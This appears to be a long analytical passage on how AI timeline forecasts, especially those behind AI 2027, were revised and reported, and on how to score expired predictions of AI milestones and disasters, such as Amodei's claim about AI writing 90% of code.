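The following month the group replaced its model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The forecasters guess how long the horizon must be before AI can do all of a company's coding, and extrapolate to that point. They allow for slower growth in chips and investment, and for the help AI gives its own developers. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the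 old one had. Most of the difference came from how much the forecasters expected AI to speed up research before it could do all the coding. They had assumed a considerable speedup in the old model and assumed a smaller one in the new model. The group says correcting the model changed its views more than any new evidence about AI did.

Kokotajlo wrote that he still felt the automation of coding could not be more than five years away, but that this intuition was probably wrong and he was mostly going with the model's later dates. Lifland instead added about a year and a half to the model's date, partly to allow for mistakes nobody had noticed yet.

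The forecast dates moved earlier again in April 2026, when the AI Futures Project reported faster progress than it had expected. Kokotajlo now thought that the time horizon was doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half as he had previously assumed. He also lowered the horizon that full automation would require, at an 80% success rate, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgement about what full automation requires, and it would have made his date earlier even if AI had improved no faster than before.

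In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the dates only slightly earlier, but added a second way of estimating them, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
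|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | "around 2030" |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder (AC) | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder (AC) | Mid-2032 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI | December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AGI | January 2035 |
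| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder (AC) | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder (AC) | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The whole team | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Between May and November 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | The whole team | AGI (TED-AI) | No single date; 35–65% chance before 2028 |

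Rows show a change of mind only if they share a forecaster and a milestone. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and his AC median later moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AGI median he gave in January 2026 is two and a half years later than the AC median he gave in April, but about a year of that difference is the gap between the two milestones. Automating coding is an early step, followed by a superhuman AI researcher and then, usually, AGI.

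Lifland's coding forecasts are nearly comparable. His median was 2030 for the superhuman coder and mid-2032 for the automated coder, the milestone that replaced it, which the group considers somewhat easier to reach. His forecast therefore probably moved later by more than the two years or so between those dates.

The last row can be compared with the first two. In November 2026 the team's members put the chance of AGI arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, so the most confident of them had an earlier median than Kokotajlo did when *AI 2027* came out.

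### The "doom delayed" stories

Most of the press noticed the revision in January 2026, when the median forecasts were near the latest dates they reached. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc said that an expert had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027 and was now changing his timeline. The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left".

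Foreign outlets passed on the Guardian's story. According to the headline of *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, published by the Croatian outlet tportal, Kokotajlo had warned of the end of the world by 2027 and then moved the deadline. The article itself gives enough detail for a reader to see that the headline is wrong. It dates the extinction ending to mid-2030 and presents it as one possible outcome. It also reports that the team had called 2027 its most likely estimate, and quotes Kokotajlo's remark that their timelines were already longer than 2027 when AI 2027 was published. Antena 3 kept the same caveats and noted that some of the team had had later dates in mind, but it mistakenly gave "mid-2030" as "the middle of the 2030s", which is about five years later.

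Both outlets reported 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project explained in its clarification that such figures came from its website, which displayed the model's output with Lifland's settings by default. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had all presented that output as Kokotajlo's view. Their reporters had then compared it with 2027, the single most likely year in Kokotajlo's old forecast, to get a change "from 2027 to 2034".

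The authors accepted part of the blame. They called the comparison wrong "but tricky", because they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. In a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a team member said they had written to each publication's contact address. Only one replied, and it denied that anything in its article was wrong.

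### Was "postponed" fair?

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by three and a half. These figures follow Lifland's practice of counting a forecast that named only a year as the middle of that year. The two men had changed their minds, since neither can have given AGI much chance of arriving during 2025 and the passing of time alone therefore explains little of the shift.

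Kokotajlo had added about two and a half years to his forecast, but a reader who saw 2027 become 2034 would think he had added seven.

The word "doom" is harder to defend. The authors revised their dates for AI capabilities, and as both Antena 3 and tportal reported, the new forecast contained no date for the destruction of humanity. The old forecast gave such a date only in a story, in one of its two endings. An editor could reasonably infer that if extinction follows superintelligence, delaying one delays the other. The Guardian's "possible" allows for that inference, but the Daily Mirror's "exactly" does not.

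The forecasts also didn't support the implication of "postponed" that the danger had gone away for a while. In December 2025, Lifland's median for AI automating coding was mid-2032, but he still gave a 10% chance that it would happen by the middle of 2027. He also gave a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085. With a range that wide, moving the median by a few years leaves much of the early risk in place.

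Over the longer run, both forecasters had moved their dates earlier overall. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. This history is approximate because some entries come from statements about other events. Kokotajlo's entry for November 2020 is his date for the point of no return, and his entry for November 2023 is about automating 99% of remote jobs. Even so, the record does not fit the claim that the forecasters only ever postponed their dates to avoid being proved wrong.

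### Fantasy, policy and the title

The change of dates helped people who had never accepted the scenario. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of AI hype, had called it "a work of fiction" and dismissed some of its conclusions as science-fiction nonsense. He later charged that policy had been built on a fantasy. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, complained that the forecast should be rebranded because its authors had called it "AI 2027" and soon afterwards expected 2030.

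Marcus is right that the scenario is fiction in form, and OpenBrain doesn't exist. His charge about policy needs more evidence. He would have to show that an official made a decision they would not have made if the date had been 2030 instead of 2027. Vance's apparent reference to the scenario doesn't show that, because he was talking about competition with China, which was already under way and doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

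Krishnan had a better case. Alexander had admitted at the launch that they kept the year partly because changing it was inconvenient, and many people who heard the title never saw his subtitle. But renaming a published forecast whenever its authors change their minds makes it harder to hold them to what they first said. A dated note at the top of the page can correct the impression the title gives while leaving the original forecast in place. The authors added one in November 2025, but they should have done so in April, when Kokotajlo's median had already moved.

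Kokotajlo replied that he had honestly held the short timeline, and the record supports him, though only on his sincerity. In February 2024, more than a year before the scenario appeared, he wrote that he expected to need "the money" within three years, because the chance of AGI would reach 50% at about that time. In January 2025 he said publicly that his median was still 2027, and a month later he said publicly that it had moved. In the clarification, the authors also said they had always been sure that somebody will eventually build AGI and superintelligence, and that it might happen soon, but had never been confident of any specific year.

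### 2027 "after all"

In November 2026, ten months after the "doom delayed" stories, the authors published a post titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", a headline bolder than their own forecast. The post forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will "likely" arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. The title omits that condition, and "after all" suggests that 2027 had once been the group's firm date and that they had since abandoned it, which is roughly what they had denied in the January clarification.

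The predicted date also varies with the method. When Lifland and colleagues extended the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line, they got July or September 2027. When they extrapolated from how much AI company staff say AI speeds up their work, they got mid-2028. When they kept only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched METR's estimate of the current pace, the median was February 2027. They wrote that they had rushed the post out because it was urgent and that it might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

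Most outsiders can't check the most important evidence in the METR report behind the revision, because Anthropic considered it proprietary and redacted it, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI then published richer data about its own models and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in their rate of progress. The two companies may differ, but a forecaster who had started from OpenAI's figures would have had much less reason to return to 2027.

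Some of the coverage this time was more careful than the authors' title. In the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), a story for the American defence site Defense One, experts say that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which keeps the uncertainty and makes 2027 the early end of a range. Mowshowitz agreed that the dates should be earlier but worried that some people were overreacting and had begun to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

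## Checking predicted milestones whose dates have passed

The dates of many older predictions have passed, though it is too early to check the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027. The hardest part of checking the older predictions is usually deciding what would count as the event.

### From the original words to a verdict

Checking a prediction starts with finding the original words, because some famous failures have no good source. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts back to their sources, found that Minsky had vehemently denied saying it once he saw it in print. The reporter also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot which could barely get down a straight corridor could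 travel about the moon for months. It would be unfair to hold Minsky to that quotation, but he can fairly be held to his own written prediction from 1967, which proved wrong, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

The next step is to settle whose jobs, which country and what kind of software the prediction covers. If possible, it is best to choose a measure before looking at any figures, because it is hard to choose fairly once you know which measure favours which side. It also helps to find the figure closest to the deadline before looking at today's, because people who start with today's figure tend to count a prediction as right even if it came true late.

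Four verdicts cover most cases:

- Met: the event happened by the deadline. If it came years ahead of the forecast, note that too, because it means the forecaster was too slow.
- Met late: the event happened, but after the deadline.
- Unmet: the deadline passed and the event still hasn't happened. If somebody predicted that AI would *not* do something by a certain date, "unmet" means that AI did it.
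- Too vague to settle: equally natural readings of the words lead to different verdicts.

If the forecaster gave a probability, judge the event first and then score the probability as usual.

### Ninety per cent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, answered a question about AI and jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He described a world in which AI writes "90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..." (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

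The first claim was due by 10 September 2025 and the second by 10 March 2026. Amodei gave no probability for either. Earlier in the conversation he had said he was 70 or 80 per cent confident that AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners would arrive within two to four years, but that figure doesn't apply to his claims about code.

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Business Insider, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), reported that AI could be writing all the code "in our software" within a year, which sounds like everyone's software. But Amodei had introduced the claim with "what we are finding", so he may have been generalising from Anthropic. He also did not say whether "code" meant the lines in finished software or everything a programmer types, including scripts that are run once and deleted.

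The prediction was far off as a claim about all software. DX, which studies programmers' productivity, asks developers at hundreds of companies how much of their code AI writes. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) gives averages of 22% for the last quarter of 2025, just after the deadline, and 27.4% for the next quarter. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) gives an average of 51.9% for the second quarter of 2026. Part of that last increase may come from the measure, because DX treats the newer figure as the share of work that developers hand to AI and doesn't claim that it counts lines. All three figures are developers' own estimates.

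Other measures give very different results. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science*, trained a classifier to recognise AI's style in more than 30 million code changes on GitHub, the main code-sharing site. The classifier attributed 29% of American developers' Python functions to AI. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) looked at the open-source packages that other software most depends on, and counted only changes whose programmers declared that they had used AI. These made up 5.32% of changes in July 2026, up from 0.48% in August 2025. The true share must be higher, since programmers can use AI without declaring it.

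Google was well ahead of the average company. AI generated 25% of its new code in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. In April 2026 Google's chief executive said the share had reached 75% and that engineers approved all of the AI-generated code (Pichai, in *Cloud Next ‘26*). He was promoting Google's cloud services and did not explain how the company measures the share.

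Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published a month after the deadline, is the most thorough check of Anthropic's own code. Redwood, an AI safety research group, charitably read the prediction as applying only to Anthropic. It concluded, partly from private conversations with Anthropic staff, that AI was writing about half of the merged code, which is code added to a shared code base for colleagues to use or the company to deploy. On a minority of teams, the share was around 90%. If you included every script that was at all useful, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, though Redwood found this hard to measure.

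A reader on the forum LessWrong doubted that the company-only reading was charitable, because he expected AI to write a larger share of the code at firms doing routine programming than at a firm building something new. That was a reasonable guess in advance, but the figures from DX and Google suggest the opposite, and nobody has published an average for a large group of companies that is higher than Anthropic's figure.

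Anthropic later reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. In a footnote, the company explains that its leaders had been saying 90% or more because they were including scripts and experimental code. It also calls the 80% figure conservative, because it can't trace every line Claude writes and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools rather than people.

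| Reading of "the code" | Nearest the deadline of September 2025 | Latest figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies' code | 22% (DX, late 2025) | 51.9% (DX, spring 2026) | Unmet |
| New code at Google | 50% (autumn 2025) | 75% (April 2026) | Unmet |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% (Redwood Research, October 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Unmet, or met late if the true share has passed 90% |
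| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Nearer 90% than 50% (Redwood Research, October 2025) | 90% or more (company leaders) | Met, possibly late |

Overall, the fairest verdict is that the prediction was not met. Most people would have taken "the code" to mean finished software, either the world's or Anthropic's, and AI was writing at most about half of either when the deadline passed. The prediction holds only if "the code" also includes throwaway scripts.

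Amodei disagrees. In autumn 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said it was true "on many teams", but "not uniformly". Redwood was more bothered by this than by the original error, and thought that journalists who reported only the first answer had not acted unreasonably. Early in 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that it had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He also said he had made the prediction eight or nine months earlier, when it had been about eleven, which would make the deadline at least two months later.

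He has a better case against people who thought he had predicted mass redundancies. In his original answer, he said that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do and judge whether its design was secure. He told Patel that AI writing 90% of the lines is a "very weak criterion" and far short of reducing the need for engineers by 90%. The evidence supports him. Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code, and the *Science* study estimated that AI had raised output by only 3.6%.

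The second claim, that AI "may" be writing essentially all the code by March 2026, is too vague to score, since "may" could mean almost any probability. AI did reach that level for some individuals, but not across Anthropic. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the head of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had written no code himself for more than two months. A spokesperson put the share of code written by AI across the company at 70% to 90%.

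The Information asked Anthropic's model Claude about Amodei's prediction, and Claude graded it "F" and called it "wildly off the mark". That grade is fair for the world's code. For Anthropic's merged code, Redwood expected the prediction to come true after 9 to 15 months instead of three to six. AI had been writing only a low single-digit percentage of that code before Claude Code came out in February 2025. A forecast of 10% for October 2025 would have been about 40 points too low, while Amodei's was about 40 points too high. By the following May, the 10% forecast would have been 70 points too low. Daring Fireball's author had put the anniversary of the prediction in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it, but when the date came he decided that Amodei's main fault was oversimplifying.

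### Ten more predictions

The table below uses the same verdicts for ten other predictions. Those from 1957 to 1962 are in Muehlhauser's study. Most of the recent ones come from the collections of Jessica Taylor (jessicata on LessWrong), who gathers AI predictions each year and evaluates those whose dates have passed.

| Prediction | Made | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon: a computer will be world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 | Met late, by 30 years |
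| Simon: a computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | 1957 | 1967 | Depends on which critics you ask | Too vague to settle |
| Simon: machines will be capable of "any work that a man can do" | 1960 | 1980 | They weren't, and still aren't | Unmet |
| I. J. Good: machines that design better machines will set off an explosion in science | 1962 | 1978 | No such explosion | Unmet |
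| Geoffrey Hinton: deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021 | Software did well on some kinds of scan, but could not do the whole job | Unmet |
| Jessica Taylor: AI will probably still fail at some word puzzles that are easy for people | 2023 | 2025 | Taylor concluded that she had underestimated AI | Unmet (too slow) |
| Elon Musk: AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | 2024 | End of 2025 | AI was better than people at some things and worse at others | Unmet |
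| The commentator teortaxesTex: a freely downloadable model will match OpenAI's o3 | 2024 | September 2025 | DeepSeek's V3.2 got similar scores in the last quarter | Met late, by up to three months |
| Gary Marcus: no AI system will solve more than four of a list of hard tasks | 2025 | End of 2025 | AI could perhaps do one or two | Met |
| Julian Schrittwieser: AI will work on its own for a full eight-hour day | 2025 | Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks that take people 12 hours | Met, at a 50% success rate |

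In 1960 the AI pioneer Simon predicted that machines would become technologically capable of any work, and people often quote this as the classic example of hype. Muehlhauser thinks they exaggerate, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage even when machines are better at everything, so this softens the prediction less than it seems to. In 1980, machines still couldn't do every kind of work.

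Good, a mathematician who had worked on codebreaking, is easier to follow because he kept giving dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted that the resulting intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. His date had moved about 16 years later since 1962, and his last range ended in about 2004 without such a machine.

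Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would overtake them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He later said that he had been speaking only about reading images and had spoken too broadly, and that he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't support his advice to stop training radiologists, because they do much more than read images.

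Musk did not say how to measure "smarter" in his prediction for 2025. He was clearer in a later prediction, where he defined digital superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything". He said it might arrive in 2025 and, if not, "next year for sure", which sets a deadline of 31 December 2026. "For sure" means a probability of 100%, so missing that deadline would refute the prediction.

Sceptics tend to forget fast forecasts like Schrittwieser's. "Work on its own for a full day" could mean several things, and Opus 4.6 meets it on METR's usual measure, which requires success on half the attempts. That is a poor rate for someone who wants to leave an AI system unsupervised all day, and the tasks that a model can finish reliably are necessarily shorter.

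### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story of AI's future that ran to 2026. People often cite it as a reason to take *AI 2027* seriously. In his Astral Codex Ten post launching *AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed the exceptions. According to the post, America restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, while Kokotajlo had expected this in mid-2024. AI first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in late 2022, while he had predicted 2025. The rise in AI-generated propaganda he forecast did not happen.

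The first two events count as met because they happened by the dates in the story, the first about a year and a half early and the second about three years early. The propaganda forecast was still unmet when Alexander wrote in April 2025. Kokotajlo underestimated how quickly AI would improve at Diplomacy and overestimated how quickly people would use AI in politics. These are different kinds of mistake, because even an accurate forecast of what AI can do doesn't tell you how quickly, or whether, people will use it as you expect.

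*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is a fuller check, covering every prediction in the story for 2022 to 2024. The column totals below correct a small addition error in the original.

| Year | Predictions marked | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| All | 35 | 19 | 7 | 9 |

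Just over half the predictions were right and a fifth were wrong. The share that were right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024, as you would expect when each year of a story builds on the one before. But there were so few predictions that changing a couple of marks would alter this pattern. The results also depend a lot on who marks the predictions. For 2024, Kokotajlo wrote that the hype would begin to fade and that growth had slowed because chatbots already had most of their likely users. A single mark has to cover both claims, even though hype and user numbers can move in opposite directions.

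This is a good record for a five-year story written before most people had heard of language models. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the story with Kokotajlo and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". But the marks barely reflect how hard each prediction was, since a forecast that AI companies will build bigger models gets the same mark as one about export controls. There is also a selection effect. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and we are still grading this post partly because it turned out well.

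*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) similarly grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight main predictions "on track" and one, that open-source models would fade, clearly wrong. Two are still open and two are too early to grade. An "on track" grade is useful for following a forecast, but it isn't final, because a prediction that is on track in 2026 can still fail in 2027. The scorecard also lists in advance what evidence would change each grade, which makes it harder to change the standards later.

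### A gold medal that both forecasters thought unlikely

In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of AI takeover, were arguing about how AI would progress. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely. They looked for a question on which their predictions would differ, and considered whether an AI system would be capable of a gold medal by the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

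In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its model's answers.

Yudkowsky gave the outcome about twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result favours Yudkowsky's view by about two to one, at least on this question. But both thought it improbable. If we take 16% as Yudkowsky's exact forecast and 8% as Christiano's, their Brier scores are 0.71 and 0.85, far worse than the 0.25 for a flat 50% forecast. Christiano's low forecast is consistent with his later admission that he had expected slower progress than occurred.

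He did better on a harder version of the question. He had given a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, under contest conditions in any year up to 2025. Neither of the gold-medal systems solved the sixth problem in 2025. A DeepMind system had solved the sixth problem in 2024, but people had first translated the problems into a formal language for it, and it needed far longer than the contestants get. If you ignore the time limit, the event happened, so whether his forecast looks good depends on the condition "under contest conditions".

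### Why lists of misses give no failure rate

Several websites collect AI predictions that failed. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 of them, from 30 people, going back to 1950. Six are Musk's. The list can't show how often people who predict AI milestones are wrong, because it excludes predictions that came true. The 44 failures would be 88% of these people's dated predictions if they made 50 between them, but only 4.4% if they made 1,000. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive with 37 records, includes forecasts that are still open as well as refuted ones, but it also excludes those that came true.

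Some of Keenable's entries are also weak examples of failed predictions, as Keenable acknowledges on the page. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, forecast a range of probabilities, but Keenable grades him on the early end, which he had only called plausible. Another entry is for a chess player who won his original bet against computers and lost later extensions of it. Amodei has two entries, one for each half of his claim about code, although he said only "may" in the second half.

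Only two of the 44 predictions were too pessimistic about AI. Rodney Brooks expected the era of deep learning to be over by 2020, and in the 1960s Hubert Dreyfus underestimated chess computers. The imbalance is probably due in part to forecasters expecting progress too soon, but also to slow forecasts rarely having a date on which anyone can check them. If you say that AI will write most code by September, critics know when to check. A forecast that this won't happen for decades could be proved wrong on any day in that period, and by then few people will remember it. Many slow forecasters never name a task or a date. The sceptic whose estimate for Anthropic's code would have been off by 40 points is hypothetical because real sceptics seldom gave a percentage.

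The most quotable forecasts aren't typical of their time. A rarely quoted 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. More than half therefore expected it by 2022 and were too optimistic, so the bias was real. But nearly three-quarters thought it would take longer than the 20 years Simon famously predicted.

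Taylor's yearly collections are fairer because she records many predictions before anyone knows the results. She also found that the evaluated predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI's progress. She warned that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive, so even her sample contains too many predictions of fast progress.

Fixing the whole set of questions before the outcomes are known avoids this problem. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) does this on a small scale, with an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, such as video and mathematics. It gives AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance for each harder one. If those probabilities are right, AI should manage about five of the ten. Readers will be able to count the hits as well as the misses.

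## Checking predicted disasters whose dates have passed

Most of the expired predictions that people collect are about milestones, but AI safety researchers are also criticised for their warnings of disaster. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said at a conference in December 2024 that these researchers had a "crying wolf problem". Companies keep releasing AI systems, the world does not end, and people begin to discount the warnings.

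Checking the complaint requires dated warnings. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worry about AI risk, looked for some soon after Roose spoke. None of the accusations the writer had collected cited a specific prediction of disaster that had since failed. The writer also asked for examples on Twitter and got none that qualified. The search was limited, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and most of the writer's followers were on the writer's side of the argument.

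Some of the accusations of failed prediction were about proposed rules. In a 2023 report The Future Society, a policy group, had asked for strict controls on models trained with more than 10²³ calculations, a level that existing models had already passed. The writer thought this threshold was a mistake but not a failed prediction. That seems right, because proposing controls on a model doesn't predict that it will cause a disaster. Critics also cite GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI held back at first because it was worried about misinformation and similar misuse, not a catastrophe. Others accuse Hinton of a failed prediction, but his 2023 forecast of smarter-than-human AI within five to 20 years can't fail until 2043.

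One writer concluded that credible people have made very few specific predictions of AI catastrophe that later proved false. This may be because they were careful, or because their predictions were too vague to be proved false.

### Why a quiet year proves little

Most warnings with deadlines are about what AI will be able to do, so the absence of an attack doesn't refute a warning about bioweapons.

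A year without a disaster can be almost no evidence about whether AI has raised the risk. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, gives a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. If these estimates are right, the chance of a year without such an epidemic is 98.5% with that AI capability and 99.7% without it. Such a year is only about 1.01 times as likely if AI lacks the capability, so checking a warning that AI has it requires testing the capability itself.

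### Yudkowsky's dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the predictions that most clearly failed. In an essay he finished revising in 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that advanced nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it and that it could destroy the planet. In 2001 he expected his small institute's AI to "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, though he called this only a guess. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* quotes both predictions.

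Neither prediction came true, but neither was about an AI disaster. In the 1999 essay, the danger was nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence to arrive first as the remedy. The 2001 prediction was a hope about his own project. According to a commenter on LessWrong, Yudkowsky said in a 2002 interview that his real guess a few years earlier had been 2008 to 2015, and that he had quoted 2005 to 2020 to be conservative. The wider range also passed without the prediction coming true.

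Yudkowsky tells visitors to his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. *On Deference* argues that his old predictions still matter, because he already had an unusually strong belief that a new technology would soon bring doom, and because at 20 he wasn't all that young. But it also says that its examples are cherry-picked and that a complete list would make him look better.

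He now seldom gives dates. In early 2024 he told a Guardian journalist, in an interview excerpted by the blog beSpacific, that if forced to put probabilities on it, he thought the time remaining looked "more like five years than 50 years". He added, "Could be two years, could be 10." Two years had passed by early 2026, but his range runs to 2034, so the prediction has not yet expired.

### Musk's five years

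In November 2014 Elon Musk sent a message about AI to John Brockman, the publisher of the website Edge. "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe," he wrote, or ten years at most. The message appeared on Edge as a comment and soon vanished. Benson (2014), in *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us*, reports that Musk had published it by accident. Some readers suspected a hoax, but International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reports that his spokespeople confirmed the message.

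The two deadlines were November 2019 and November 2024. Musk gave no probability, and "something seriously dangerous" could mean almost anything. *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a LessWrong post from the same week, notes the wide gap between the 2010 "flash crash", a brief collapse in American share prices, and the end of the world. One commenter's standard was so loose that the prediction could hardly fail. They would have counted it as true if bots had eliminated 10% of jobs, or had become better than people at solving the puzzles websites use to block bots.

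Musk was more specific in the rest of the message. He said that he wasn't talking about narrow AI, and he described companies trying to stop bad superintelligences from "escaping into the Internet". If he meant that danger, the prediction had not come true by either deadline, because no superintelligence existed. A defender could argue that Musk gave a date only for the *risk*, but that reading would make the prediction impossible to disprove, because a risk can exist without anything going wrong.

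His loudest critic in the LessWrong thread also made a prediction that failed. This commenter, who worked on AI, called such fears pseudo-scientific and expected his own team to achieve "trans-sapient performance", meaning better than human on a wide range of tasks, by 2018.

### An adviser's two years

On 5 June 2023, The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* reported a television interview with Matt Clifford, who was advising the British prime minister. He had said that within two years AI could be capable of advances that "kill many humans". Verdict's headline, *AI could kill many humans in next two years, warns Sunak adviser*, applied the two-year timeframe to the killing itself. IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns* reported Clifford's objection that headlines like this did not reflect his views. The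 Verdict article also reported that he placed AI overtaking human intelligence within two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum".

His deadline passed in June 2025 without a mass killing, though he hadn't predicted one. His claim about capability is too vague to settle because he didn't say how much of the work AI would have to do. He also claimed that people could already use AI to create new recipes for bioweapons, which is easier to check. Seven weeks after he said this, Dario Amodei gave the US Senate a more cautious account of what the same generation of models could do.

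### Amodei's warning to the Senate

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) described six months of research by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. Some of the steps in causing harm with biology require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could supply some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated to the models he expected in two to three years and saw a "substantial risk" that, without appropriate guardrails, they would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces".

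Amodei testified on 25 July 2023, so the deadline fell between July 2025 and July 2026. He described a "substantial risk" without giving a probability, and the forecast applied only if guardrails were lacking. It concerned a capability that he said could greatly increase the number of people technically able to carry out a large-scale biological attack, but he did not predict that anyone would carry one out.

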